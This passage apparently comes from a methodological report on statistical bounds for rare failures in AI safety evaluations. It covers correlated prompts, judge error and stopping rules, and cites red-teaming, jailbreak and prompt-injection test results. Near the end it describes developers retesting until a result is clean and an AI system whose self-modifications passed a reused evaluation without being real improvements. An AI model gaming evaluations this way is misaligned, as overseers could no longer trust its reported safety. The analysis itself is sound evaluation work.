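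*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher correlation. Its benchmark tests whether a model can choose the right maintenance action for industrial equipment, and 5,180 of its questions come from 118 rules written by experts. The average correlation within a rule is 0.896 and the design effect is about 40, so the 5,180 questions are worth about 130 independent ones. The p-value for the difference between the top two models was 0.15 when the questions were treated as independent and 0.51 when the models were compared rule by rule.

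Other figures in the paper suggest that the correlation between single questions is much lower than 0.896. The intervals De Silva and colleagues calculated from the rules were 3.2 times as wide as those that treated questions as independent, which implies a design effect of about 10. The standard deviation of accuracy between rules was 0.222, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.2 to 0.25. A value near 0.9 would make sense as the reliability of a rule's average over its roughly 44 questions. On this reading, the 5,180 questions are equivalent to about 500 independent ones, which still reduces the effective sample size by about 90%.

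Whether ρ calls for a correction also depends on how the evaluator chooses the sample. Qiu grouped the problems in another mathematics benchmark, MATH-500, by subject and difficulty, and found a correlation of 0.40 within groups. When every sample had the same mix of subjects and difficulties, ordinary intervals had 99% coverage and needed no correction. A safety evaluator who fixes the share of prompts from each harm category likewise removes the variation that comes from a changing mix of categories, but correlation between variants of one template would remain.

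### What is known about safety prompts

Published measurements on safety prompts are scarce, and none of those described here gives ρ for a frontier model with rare failures.

The closest example comes from Xu and colleagues, who tested whether further training had weakened an eight-billion-parameter model's refusals. They sampled four responses to each of 50 mildly harmful requests and found design effects between 1.8 and 2.8. With four responses per request, this implies a correlation of about 0.27 to 0.60 between responses to the same request. An earlier version with only ten requests had suggested that training reduced refusals by ten percentage points, but that effect disappeared with 50 requests.

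If the same range of correlation applied to 72 scenarios with ten runs each, the upper bound after a clean result would be 0.9% to 1.7% using the beta-binomial model and 1.4% to 2.6% using the effective sample size. But this was a small test of one model, and the correlation could be quite different for prompt injection attacks on a coding agent.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each on four small open models, using several temperatures and random seeds. The paper doesn't report an intraclass correlation, but its results imply a strong one. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, refused 92.5% of the time. If the runs had been independent with that refusal rate for every prompt, about 79% of prompts would have received at least one response that wasn't a refusal. The verdict changed for only 27.7% of prompts, even though Larsen also counted changes between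 partial and full compliance.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 safety-related prompts about biological research, with five trials per model and prompt, and reports a correlation of about 0.022 between trials with the same prompt. This low figure pools all the models, whose refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Each trial shared its prompt with 94 others, only four of them from the same model, so the figure mostly compares different models. Repeated runs of a single model on the same prompt could be far more alike.

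In the same study, the width of the interval depended heavily on the choice of cluster. Weidener and colleagues estimated that the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for models accessed through Anthropic's interface as for the others. The 95% interval ran from 15 to 30 when they treated prompts as the clusters, and from 6 to 78 when they treated models as the clusters.

Kaur finds a hint of strong correlation in the Claude 2 test, in which four of 328 prompts failed. According to Anthropic's model card, about half of the responses to one of those four prompts were affected. If that prompt is typical of those that fail, ρ is around 0.5. One prompt is too little evidence to choose a value for ρ, but it is a good reason not to assume ρ is zero.

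## Interval methods that allow for correlation

For 72 scenarios with ten runs each and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate ranges from 0.42% to 4.1%, depending on the intraclass correlation ρ. Several standard methods adjust an interval for correlated trials, but most estimate the correlation from the pattern of failures, so they work when an evaluation has found a fair number of failures but not when it has found none.

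### Clustered standard errors

The usual adjustment for language models is the clustered standard error, which Evan Miller recommended in 2024 for benchmarks that ask several questions about one passage. As Bowyer and colleagues set it out, the evaluator takes the ordinary variance of the observed rate and adds a term for every pair of trials in the same cluster:

SE² = p̂(1 − p̂)/n + (1/n²) × Σ (yᵢ − p̂)(yⱼ − p̂)

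Here y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different trials that share a cluster. Two failures in one cluster add a large positive term, while a failure paired with a pass adds a small negative one. The 95% interval is p̂ ± 1.96 × SE.

For the 42 successes in 720 attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, the interval depends heavily on how the successes were spread over the 72 scenarios:

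| How the 42 successes are spread | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored (all trials treated as independent) | 0.87 points | 4.1% to 7.5% |
| One success in each of 42 scenarios | 0.58 points | 4.7% to 7.0% |
| Ten successes in each of four scenarios, two in a fifth | 2.7 points | 0.5% to 11.1% |

When there are no failures, every term in the formula is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, just as it does without the adjustment for clusters.

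The clustered standard error also can't detect positive correlation until some cluster contains at least two failures. With 1 failure in 720 trials, each within-cluster pair that includes the failure adds a negative term, and the clustered standard error comes out about 0.6% smaller than the ordinary one, even if the true correlation is high.

### The cluster bootstrap

The cluster bootstrap resamples whole clusters instead of single trials. Like the ordinary bootstrap, it gives an interval of zero width when no failures are observed.

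Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026), in *BioDisclose*, used this method in a safety evaluation with strongly related prompts. They wrote 24 scenarios about the misuse of biomedical research, four in each of six risk areas, and turned each into 20 prompts by varying the framing and wording. They graded the responses of five AI systems on a four-level scale from refusal to a complete, executable procedure. Claude Sonnet 5 gave detailed technical information or worse in 9.2% of its 480 responses, and a complete procedure in one (0.2%).

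For that one response, a bootstrap over scenarios would give an interval from 0% to about 0.6%. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval for 1 failure in 480 independent trials reaches 1.2%. The bootstrap's upper limit is about half as high, even though the bootstrap is meant to widen the interval to allow for related prompts. If the evaluator counts scenarios instead of prompts, one failure in 24 gives an upper limit of 21%.

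Zhu and colleagues also report that Claude gave no detailed disclosures in several of the risk areas. Each area's 80 prompts come from only four scenarios. For such an area, a bootstrap over scenarios would give an interval of 0% to 0%. The 95% upper bound is 3.7% if the 80 prompts are independent and 53% if each scenario counts as one trial, so these results are weak evidence about other scenarios in the same area.

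The bootstrap can also be unreliable with too few clusters, even when failures are common. Qiu tested it on GSM-Symbolic, the school mathematics benchmark built from templates. With 100 problems, the nominal 95% interval contained the true score 97% of the time when the problems came from 50 templates, 93% with 20 templates and 85% with ten. With 40 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, coverage was 91% when the tasks came from eight software projects, 82% with four, 53% with two and 0% with one. With a single project, every resample is the same set of tasks, so the interval has no width.

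### The Korn-Graubard interval

Korn and Graubard proposed a different adjustment in 1998, in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*. It was meant for surveys that sample people in groups, such as households in the same county. Clopper-Pearson intervals don't apply to such data, so survey statisticians were using the normal approximation even for rare outcomes. Korn and Graubard kept the Clopper-Pearson formula and changed its inputs.

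The evaluator first estimates the variance of the observed rate, allowing for clusters as the clustered standard error does. Dividing p̂(1 − p̂) by this variance gives the effective sample size, n*. A further adjustment makes n* somewhat smaller when there are few clusters, because the variance estimate is then imprecise. The evaluator then puts n* and the matching number of failures, n* × p̂, into the beta-distribution form of the Clopper-Pearson limits, which accepts the fractional number of failures that usually results.

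In the last row of the table above, five scenarios account for all 42 successes. The effective sample size is 75, or 73 after the further adjustment, with 4.2 effective failures. The interval runs from 1.7% to 14%, compared with 0.5% to 11.1% from the clustered standard error. It is asymmetric, as an interval for so few failures should be. If the successes come from 42 different scenarios, the calculation gives an effective sample size of about 1,600, more than the number of trials. In that case, US health statisticians use the actual number of trials, so that a chance even spread of successes doesn't make the interval too narrow.

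This interval is standard in US health statistics. *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017) requires it for percentages from complex surveys and suppresses any percentage with an effective sample size below 30. According to CDC's *Health, United States*, the method works well for proportions near zero and is generally conservative. *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure*, a manual for the statistics program SAS, applies the same substitution to the Wilson, Jeffreys and uniform-prior intervals.

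Korn and Graubard described the simulations they used to test the method as limited. *Confidence intervals for proportions estimated from complex sample designs* later questioned whether those simulations applied to a New Zealand gambling survey, which estimated that 0.5% of people were pathological gamblers. Unlike the surveys Korn and Graubard had simulated, it had small clusters and gave people's answers very unequal weights. An AI evaluation with 72 scenarios and ten runs of each also differs greatly from a national health survey.

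### What survey statisticians do when there are no events

The Korn-Graubard calculation is undefined when there are no observed failures, because the observed rate and its estimated variance are both zero, making the effective sample size zero divided by zero. Parker and colleagues tell analysts to use the actual sample size then and to flag the estimate for review by a senior official, who can publish or suppress it. For large reports, the agency may suppress all flagged estimates automatically.

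Under this rule, 0 failures in 72 scenarios with ten runs each would get the same interval as 720 independent trials, 0% to 0.51%. The rule therefore makes no adjustment for clustering when there are no failures, the result that safety evaluators most want to interpret. After a single failure, the estimated effective sample size exceeds 720, so the only adjustment left is the small correction for the number of clusters.

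AI evaluators who use the survey rule's formula should also copy its safeguards. A reviewer checks each estimate of zero, and the agency flags estimates with fewer than eight degrees of freedom. The degrees of freedom are usually the number of clusters minus the number of separately sampled groups. Below eight, the variance estimate is uncertain by 50% or more. A BioDisclose risk area with no failures would need review on both grounds, since its four scenarios leave only three degrees of freedom.

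### Kaur's objection to the substitution

The Korn-Graubard method depends on the substitution that Kaur calls a heuristic. Kaur's template for reporting AI red-team tests rules it out but allows an adjusted bound from either a beta-binomial model or generalised estimating equations, a regression method for grouped data.

A Korn-Graubard interval doesn't have the Clopper-Pearson coverage guarantee, so a developer shouldn't describe it as exact. It can still be a good approximation, and the alternatives have no guarantee either. A beta-binomial interval is accurate only if failure rates vary between clusters according to a beta distribution. Generalised estimating equations have the same problem as the clustered standard error when there are no failures. They usually model the log-odds of failure, which then have no finite estimate.

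Kaur's template also includes the ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound on the actual number of trials, alongside the adjusted one. Many readers would take the ordinary bound, 0.42% for the Claude Code test, as covering prompt injection in general. The 4.1% scenario-level bound would be safer to report alongside the adjusted one.

The Korn-Graubard interval is a sensible choice when there are a reasonable number of clusters and several of them contain failures. When no failures are observed, both it and the beta-binomial model require a value of ρ from another source. Substituting the effective sample size for the actual one is then the more cautious choice, but the value of ρ matters more than the choice of method.

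### The hierarchical beta-binomial model

A Bayesian evaluator can treat ρ as unknown and estimate it along with the failure rate. This takes the beta-binomial model, rewritten in terms of the overall failure rate, θ, and a concentration parameter, d, and adds a prior for each. The failure rate of cluster t is θₜ:

θₜ ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))

The intraclass correlation is then

ρ = 1/(d + 1)

A large d therefore means weak correlation, and a d near zero means strong correlation.

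To fit this model, Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior for θ and a Gamma(1, 1) prior for d, which has its highest density at zero and a mean of 1. Their short program draws 10,000 pairs of θ and d from these priors, then resamples the pairs in proportion to how probable each one makes the observed cluster totals. It takes the interval from the resampled values of θ.

The program needs two changes for rare failures. Only about 250 of the 10,000 draws from a uniform prior will have a failure rate below 2.5%. After a large evaluation with no failures, nearly all the weight falls on those draws, so the upper bound varies noticeably between runs. Calculating the posterior on a fine grid of θ and d avoids this. The program also returns the equal-tailed interval, which always excludes zero, so the evaluator should use the one-sided bound.

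### How well the model did in simulations

Bowyer and colleagues compared the hierarchical model with other methods on simulated clustered data. Methods that ignored clusters had poor coverage, and intervals based on clustered standard errors also had too little coverage in small samples. Only the hierarchical model reached the stated coverage at every sample size.

As in the simulation with independent questions, the data came from the Bayesian model itself, with the same priors, so the model's intervals were bound to have the right coverage on average. The comparison shows that clustered standard errors are unreliable in small samples, but it can't show that the hierarchical model is right for real evaluations.

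Bowyer and colleagues partly addressed this by changing the distribution of overall success rates, and the model's coverage stayed close to ideal. But they don't describe any test with a different distribution for d, and they still drew it from Gamma(1, 1) in the tests with fixed success rates. The tests therefore provide no evidence about what happens when the evaluator's prior for the correlation is wrong.

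The Gamma(1, 1) prior strongly favors high values of ρ. It gives a median ρ of 0.59 and only about a 1 in 8,000 chance that ρ is below 0.1. Qiu measured a median ρ of 0.034 on SWE-bench Verified, and under this prior the chance of a value that low is less than one in a trillion.

The comparison by Bowyer and colleagues also left out the Korn-Graubard interval, a relevant alternative. They wrote that they knew of no readily available frequentist methods for clustered data of this kind.

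### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has released software for a broader family of hierarchical models. AISI's *HiBayES* describes models in which results can vary by domain, subdomain, item and AI model. These models share information across levels, so the estimate for a subdomain with few questions moves closer to the average of neighbouring subdomains. The software also compares how well different statistical models fit the same data.

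AISI tried it on three problems: one language model on several benchmarks, two language models across subdomains, and four language models on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks for AI agents. On GAIA, the models tended to solve a given task in nearly all runs or almost none. A beta-binomial model fitted these results better than a binomial one, as we would expect if repeated runs were strongly correlated.

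All three tests used public capability benchmarks with plenty of successes and failures. HiBayES could help a safety evaluator who has tested several AI models on the same scenarios, if some of them failed and one never did. A hierarchical model can use the failures to estimate how much failure rates vary between scenarios, then apply that estimate to the AI model that never failed. This assumes that its failure rates vary between scenarios in much the same way.

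### A clean result cannot determine ρ

When an evaluation finds no failures, the data contain almost no information for estimating ρ in the hierarchical model, because a failure rate of zero fits them perfectly whatever ρ is.

The bound therefore depends heavily on the prior for ρ. Suppose two evaluators analyse the 72 scenarios with ten clean runs each, both using a uniform prior for the overall failure rate. One uses the Gamma(1, 1) prior for d. The other expects weak correlation, as in SWE-bench Verified, and treats all values of ρ between 0 and 0.1 as equally likely.

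| Prior for the correlation | Prior chance that ρ is below 0.1 | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| d ~ Gamma(1, 1) | 0.01% | 2.5% |
| ρ uniform from 0 to 0.1 | 100% | 0.51% |

The bounds differ by a factor of five, and the 720 results cannot show which evaluator is right. A prior that treats all values of ρ from 0 to 1 as equally likely gives about 2.5%, almost the same as the first row. Both priors put most of their probability on strong correlation, so their agreement is no reason to trust 2.5%.

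The posterior can also give a false impression that the evaluator has learned something about ρ. With the Gamma(1, 1) prior, the median of ρ rises from 0.59 before the evaluation to 0.72 after it, although no trial failed. The rise comes from the uniform prior for the failure rate, which allows for high rates. If the rate is high, a clean result is much more likely when failures are concentrated in a few scenarios.

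Even the higher of the two bounds is not guaranteed to have 95% coverage. If 3% of scenarios always produce a failure and the others never do, a random sample of 72 will contain none of the failing scenarios 11% of the time. The evaluator would then report a bound of 2.5%, which is below the true rate of 3%. Only the scenario-level bound of 4.1% has 95% coverage for every value of ρ. An evaluator who wants to report a lower number should publish the prior for ρ and show how the bound changes under a more pessimistic one.

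### Estimating ρ from pilot data

An evaluator can instead estimate ρ from other data. Qiu tested this on GSM-Symbolic, whose templates came from 100 original questions. Qiu set aside 15 of those questions and used all the templates based on them to estimate ρ for variants of the same template. Qiu then drew sets of 100 problems from the remaining questions, calculated ordinary 95% intervals, and multiplied their widths by the square root of the design effect.

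For ten templates with ten problems each, the estimated ρ of 0.74 makes the interval 2.8 times as wide. This correction raised coverage on the sets with several problems per template from as low as 54% to between 93% and 98%. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu estimated ρ from ten other AI systems' results on the same tasks, and the corrected intervals had 94% to 95% coverage. The correction worked even when all 40 tasks came from one project, where the cluster bootstrap had 0% coverage. This is because the other systems' results included differences between projects, which can't be estimated from a single project.

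Those results are for pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed. Qiu also tested pass@16, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. For pass@16, the corrected intervals covered the true score only 85% of the time with 20 templates and 76% with ten. Qiu suggests that the pilot was too small to estimate ρ for pass@16, or that the simple correction leaves out features of the sampling that matter more for pass@16 than for pass@1. Using 24 pilot questions instead of 15 raised coverage to 88% and 82%, so the small pilot explains part of the shortfall but perhaps not all of it.

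The pilot and the evaluation also should not share original questions. Qiu first split the templates at random within each difficulty level, so most of the original questions in the pilot also appeared in the evaluation as easier or harder templates. Splitting by original question instead made no difference for single attempts, but it lowered coverage for the best of 16 from 80% to 76% with ten templates. A safety evaluator who builds several templates from one attack idea should likewise keep all of them in either the pilot or the evaluation.

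A pilot can need more model calls than the evaluation it supports. Qiu's pilot used 2,560, compared with 1,600 for one evaluation of 100 problems. A pilot makes sense when the evaluator will reuse the estimate many times, or when earlier results already exist. On SWE-bench Verified, results from three earlier systems were enough to predict the spread of scores for a typical new one, with a median error of about 1%.

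When an evaluation records no failures, the estimated standard error is zero, so multiplying it by 2.8 to allow for correlation still gives an interval of zero width. The evaluator has to put the within-scenario correlation ρ, estimated from the pilot, into the effective sample size or the beta-binomial model instead. For 72 scenarios with ten failure-free runs each, a ρ of 0.74 gives an effective sample size of 94 and a one-sided 95% upper bound of 3.1% on the failure rate.

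### Why rare failures may cluster differently

The main objection to borrowing ρ is that its value depends on which outcome the evaluator counts. In Qiu's pilots, the median ρ was 0.74 for single attempts but 0.28 for the best of 16, although the model, templates and responses were the same for both. For the best of 16, ρ ranged from 0 to 0.61 across individual pilots. Using 0.28 instead of 0.74 would lower the bound in the last example from 3.1% to 1.5%.

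A safety evaluator usually has to extrapolate further, from a common outcome to a rare one. Claude Sonnet 5's results on BioDisclose include about 44 responses with detailed technical information, which may be enough to estimate roughly how strongly such responses cluster by scenario. They include only one complete procedure, which isn't enough to estimate clustering. Using the correlation from the detailed responses for complete procedures would assume that both cluster equally strongly.

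There are good reasons to expect ρ to be lower for rare failures than for common outcomes, and others to expect it to be higher. Suppose each scenario pushes the model towards failure by some amount, each run adds random variation of the same typical size, and the model fails when the total crosses a threshold. If both amounts are normally distributed, ρ is 0.33 when half of all trials fail but only 0.12 when 1% fail. In this model, rare failures depend more on unusual runs, so using a correlation estimated from a common outcome would make the bound too high.

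Rare failures can also come from a specific gap in safety training. A model might refuse every attack except those that use one kind of disguise, which works nearly every time. The failure rate across scenarios could then be 1% while ρ is close to 1. Errors on mathematics problems, which come in all degrees of difficulty, would not reveal this high correlation, so a bound based on the correlation between those errors would be too low.

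Changing the model causes a similar problem, because ρ also varies between models. An older model that fails often is the most convenient source of pilot data, but the developer may have trained the new model to avoid those failures. Such training will have lowered ρ if it removed weaknesses that affected whole scenarios and left occasional random lapses, and raised it if it removed the random lapses but missed one of those weaknesses.

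The most relevant pilot would use the same kind of failure, similar templates and a closely related model. Even then, the evaluator should treat the estimate of ρ as a range. The upper end of that range is the better input for a safety claim, because a higher ρ gives a higher bound on the failure rate.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Every Bayesian method described so far requires a complete prior, including details about which the evaluator has no real opinion. Conservative Bayesian inference, developed for assessing safety-critical software, requires the evaluator to state only a few beliefs. It then uses the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable conclusion.

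Suppose the evaluator is willing to say only that there is a probability c that the failure rate is at most ε. After n independent trials without a failure, how confident can they be that the rate is at most some higher limit b? The worst prior puts all of the probability c exactly at ε, since that is the permitted rate that makes a clean result least likely. It puts the rest just above b, the rate that violates the limit while making a clean result as likely as possible. The resulting confidence is

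c(1 − ε)ⁿ / [ c(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − b)ⁿ ]

After 300 trials with no failures, an evaluator who is 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 0.1% gets a 95% upper bound of 0.35%. An evaluator who is only 50% sure gets 1.1%, slightly higher than the Clopper-Pearson bound of 0.99%. No prior consistent with the same belief can give a higher bound, so a critic has to dispute the belief.

Salako and Zhao (2023) extended the approach to dependent tests in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. They treat independence as another belief that the assessor may doubt, and derive bounds for software that has shown no failures. Their example of a nuclear power plant's protection system shows that assuming independence can make an assessment far too optimistic.

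The same reasoning works for the 72 scenarios with ten clean runs each. Suppose an evaluator is 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, and has some doubt about whether repeated runs of a scenario are independent. In the worst case, the doubt applies where it does most damage: the failure rate is high and all ten runs of a scenario always agree. The 95% upper bound is then:

| Probability that runs of a scenario are not independent | 95% upper bound |
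|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 5% | 1.1% |
| 10% or more | 2.0% |

A 5% doubt about independence raises the bound more than fivefold. If the failure rate were 1%, independent runs would almost certainly have exposed it, while perfectly correlated runs would miss it nearly half the time. After the clean result, nearly all the remaining probability of a high failure rate therefore comes from the possibility that the runs are correlated.

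These bounds still depend on the initial 90% confidence, which needs support from outside the evaluation, such as results from closely related models. An evaluator who is only 50% sure that the rate is at most 0.1%, and who can't rule out perfect correlation, gets a bound of 5.0%. The scenario-level bound of 4.1% is lower and requires no prior belief about the failure rate, so that evaluator should report it instead.

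## Scoring errors, stopping rules and repeated testing

The bounds so far assume that the judge's verdicts are correct and that the evaluator chose the number of trials before testing began. But judges miss some failures and flag some harmless responses, and evaluators often decide whether to continue after seeing results. Either problem can distort a bound more than the choice of interval method does.

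### Flagged responses and real failures

An evaluator who counts a judge's flags gets an interval for the rate of flagged responses. The rate of real failures, meaning responses that a careful human reviewer would count as failures, can be very different. The relationship depends on the judge's **sensitivity**, the probability that it flags a real failure, and its **specificity**, the probability that it passes a response that isn't one. If p is the real failure rate, the flagged rate is

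q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Suppose the real failure rate is 0.1% and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. In 100,000 trials there will be about 100 real failures, and the judge will flag about 80 of them. It will also flag about 999 of the 99,900 other responses. The flagged rate is therefore about 1.08%, almost 11 times the real rate, and only about 7% of the flagged responses are real failures.

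*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. Its automated judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were real failures. The team then required repeated runs of a judge to agree before flagging a response, chose a judge model for each type of failure, and told the judges to fail only clear violations. The new judges raised 88 flags, of which 43 were real failures.

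Solving the equation for p gives the **Rogan-Gladen correction**, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease surveys that use imperfect tests:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this turns the flagged rate of 1.08% back into 0.1%. But a small error in the specificity changes the result a lot. If the evaluator believed the specificity was 98.9% instead of 99%, the corrected rate would be −0.03%. Measuring specificity to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 38,000 hand-labelled harmless responses.

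*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction reduces this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, which another study estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

When failures are rare, it is usually easier to have people check every flag. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses produces about three false flags in 300 trials. But checking flags doesn't reveal the failures the judge missed, so the evaluator still needs to know the judge's sensitivity.

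### A clean result from an imperfect judge

If the judge flags 0 of 300 responses, the upper bound on the flagged rate is 0.99%. If the judge has 80% sensitivity, the flagged rate is at least 0.8 times the real failure rate, so the upper bound on the real failure rate is 0.99% ÷ 0.8, or 1.24%. This bound holds at any specificity, because false flags can only make a result of zero flags less likely.

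The full Rogan-Gladen correction can give a negative upper bound here. With a specificity of 99%, it turns the 0.99% bound into −0.01%, which would rule out every possible failure rate. A judge with that specificity would flag none of 300 harmless responses only 4.9% of the time, so the judge's specificity on these responses was probably higher than 99%. When the judge flags no responses, the evaluator should assume a specificity of 100%, which gives the highest bound.

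The sensitivity is also uncertain, because evaluators estimate it by running the judge on known failures, and a model that rarely fails provides few of them. One cautious method is to divide a 97.5% upper bound on the flagged rate, which is 1.22% here, by a 97.5% lower bound on the sensitivity. The chances of error add up to at most 5%, so the result is still a 95% upper bound:

| Known failures the judge caught | Lower bound on sensitivity | Upper bound on real failure rate |
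|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 44% | 2.8% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% | 1.7% |
| 12 of 12 | 74% | 1.7% |
| 79 of 79 | 95% | 1.3% |

The last two rows use the smallest and largest sets of known failures from MagicSchool. MagicSchool's new judges detected every case, but Rohlfs and colleagues had designed the cases to be unmistakable, so sensitivity to subtler failures could be much lower.

A Bayesian evaluator can model the sensitivity with its own beta distribution. If the judge catches 8 of 10 known failures, uniform priors for the sensitivity and the failure rate give an upper bound of about 1.4%. This bound is half the one in the table because the Bayesian calculation averages over the plausible sensitivities instead of assuming one of the lowest.

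*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (Flor, Weiß and colleagues, 2020) tested this approach on about a million simulated datasets. Its intervals had coverage close to 95%, as did those from a frequentist method by Lang and Reiczigel. Clopper-Pearson intervals that treated the estimated sensitivity and specificity as exact had much lower coverage. The simulated rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so the study is only weak evidence about rare failures.

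### Recent methods for model-judged evaluations

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted the Lang-Reiczigel interval to language models that grade other models. Their simulated judge correctly graded 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. Each evaluation had 1,000 test answers and 200 human-labelled ones for measuring the judge's errors. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 accuracy levels, the corrected intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time, while intervals based on the raw scores almost never contained it at most levels.

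They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two models' answers. Coverage for six models was 95% to 99%, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which is far too wide for rare failures. The lowest non-zero error rate in the simulations was 5%.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses certification, in which the evaluator wants to show that a failure rate is below some threshold. The method measures the judge's errors on a small human-labelled set, then uses the judge to label a much larger one. The main simulation had 100 human labels, 10,000 judge labels and a threshold of 25%.

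Feng and colleagues also derive a condition for when the corrected estimate is better than one from people grading a random sample without the judge. For a real failure rate of 0.1%, a threshold of 0.2% and the judge from the first example, the condition is far from met. Even with unlimited judge labels, the corrected estimate would have about 17 times the variance of the estimate from human grading alone. They warn that their normal approximations may be inaccurate for rare failures, and suggest Clopper-Pearson bounds as a possible improvement.

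### When a judge's error rates change

All these corrections assume that the judge makes errors at the same rates in the evaluation as in the data used to measure those rates. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) gives an example where this assumption fails badly. He summarises a judge's accuracy as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 when grading Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 when grading Gemma 3's. Using a single set of error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better.

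Safety judges have the same problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges validated on one model's outputs became less accurate on other models' outputs. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), a judge's false positive rate, measured against another language model's labels, ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt condition. Updating the judge can also change the results. At MagicSchool, one update cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day.

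*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional* (Pal, 2026) tested twelve models with plain harmful requests, and the judge flagged 1.8% of responses from the best models. If the judge's false positive rate were above about 1.8%, all of those flags could be false. On another dataset, the same style of judge had a false positive rate of about 12%.

Published error rates can also have the wrong denominator. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compared a judge with human experts on 270 responses and reported a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7%, but both are shares of all 270 responses. The paper's other figures imply that the judge missed about 13% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless ones. Its specificity was therefore about 87%, rather than the 96% implied by the reported false positive rate.

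The full table of counts avoids this confusion. In *SARSteer* (2025), the judge flagged 183 of 186 responses that people considered unsafe and 43 of 314 that they considered safe, so its sensitivity was 98% and its specificity 86%. If such a judge flagged nothing, correcting for its errors would hardly change the upper bound. But this would rarely happen, because the judge would wrongly flag about 41 of every 300 harmless responses.

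### Stopping early and adding trials

If the results help to decide when testing stops, the same counts can justify a different bound.

Suppose an evaluator plans to stop at the first failure, and it comes on trial 300. The usual Clopper-Pearson 95% upper bound for 1 failure in 300 trials is 1.57%. Under this plan, however, a long wait is evidence of a low rate, and the exact bound is 1.00%, the rate at which 299 passes in a row would have a 5% chance. The usual bound is higher, so it is safe to use here. The observed rate is a poor estimate, though, because some tests stop after only a few trials. If the real rate is 1%, the observed rate averages 4.7% across all tests run under this plan.

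Adding trials after a failure makes it more likely that a model will pass when it shouldn't. Suppose a developer wants an upper bound below 1%, which requires 299 trials with no failures, 473 with one or 628 with two. The developer stops at 299 trials if there are no failures, otherwise continues to 473, and then continues to 628 if there has been more than one failure. A model with a real failure rate of 1% has a 5.0% chance of passing at the first check and a 9.3% chance of passing at one of the three checks. With no limit on the number of trials, the usual bound would eventually fall below the real rate, whatever that rate was.

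### Retesting until the result is clean

A developer can also discard a failed test and start again. Kaur calculates that if certification requires 299 prompts without a failure, a model with a 1% failure rate has a less than 5% chance of being wrongly certified in a single test. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one clean result is 40%. A reader who saw only the clean result but knew that the developer had allowed up to ten attempts would need an upper bound on the failure rate of 1.75% instead of 1.00%.

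This can happen without dishonesty. A developer may find a plausible fault in each failed run, such as a badly worded prompt or a server error, and look less carefully for faults in runs that pass.

Developers often also change the model between attempts, so the earlier results describe a different model. Repeated testing on the same prompts is still a problem, because the developer can fix the failures on those prompts without making similar failures rarer elsewhere. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in an AI system that repeatedly modified a machine learning program. In each of 200 rounds, the system proposed up to eight changes and tested them on the same evaluation set. Under some existing methods, up to 20.7% of accepted changes were not real improvements.

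Their own method reduced this to 0%. The system received no scores, only notice of which change, if any, the method had accepted. The method also divided the permitted chance of error among all possible sequences of decisions. A simpler option for a safety evaluator is to keep a fresh set of prompts for the final test and use it once.

### The Bayesian reply

The posterior doesn't depend on the stopping rule, provided that the rule uses only the recorded results and the prior stays the same. With 299 passes followed by a failure, the probability of the data is proportional to p(1 − p)²⁹⁹ whether the evaluator planned 300 trials or planned to stop at the first failure. A uniform prior therefore gives the same upper bound in both cases:

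| Plan | Exact frequentist bound | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 trials | 1.57% | 1.57% | 1.30% |
| Stop at the first failure | 1.00% | 1.57% | 1.00% |

The Jeffreys bound changes with the stopping rule because the Jeffreys prior depends on the testing plan. The prior is Beta(½, ½) for a fixed number of trials and Beta(0, ½) when testing stops at the first failure. In *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, de Heide and Grünwald (2017) argue more generally that Bayesian methods can lose their robustness to optional stopping when people use default priors. They were responding to Rouder's argument that optional stopping is no problem for Bayesians.

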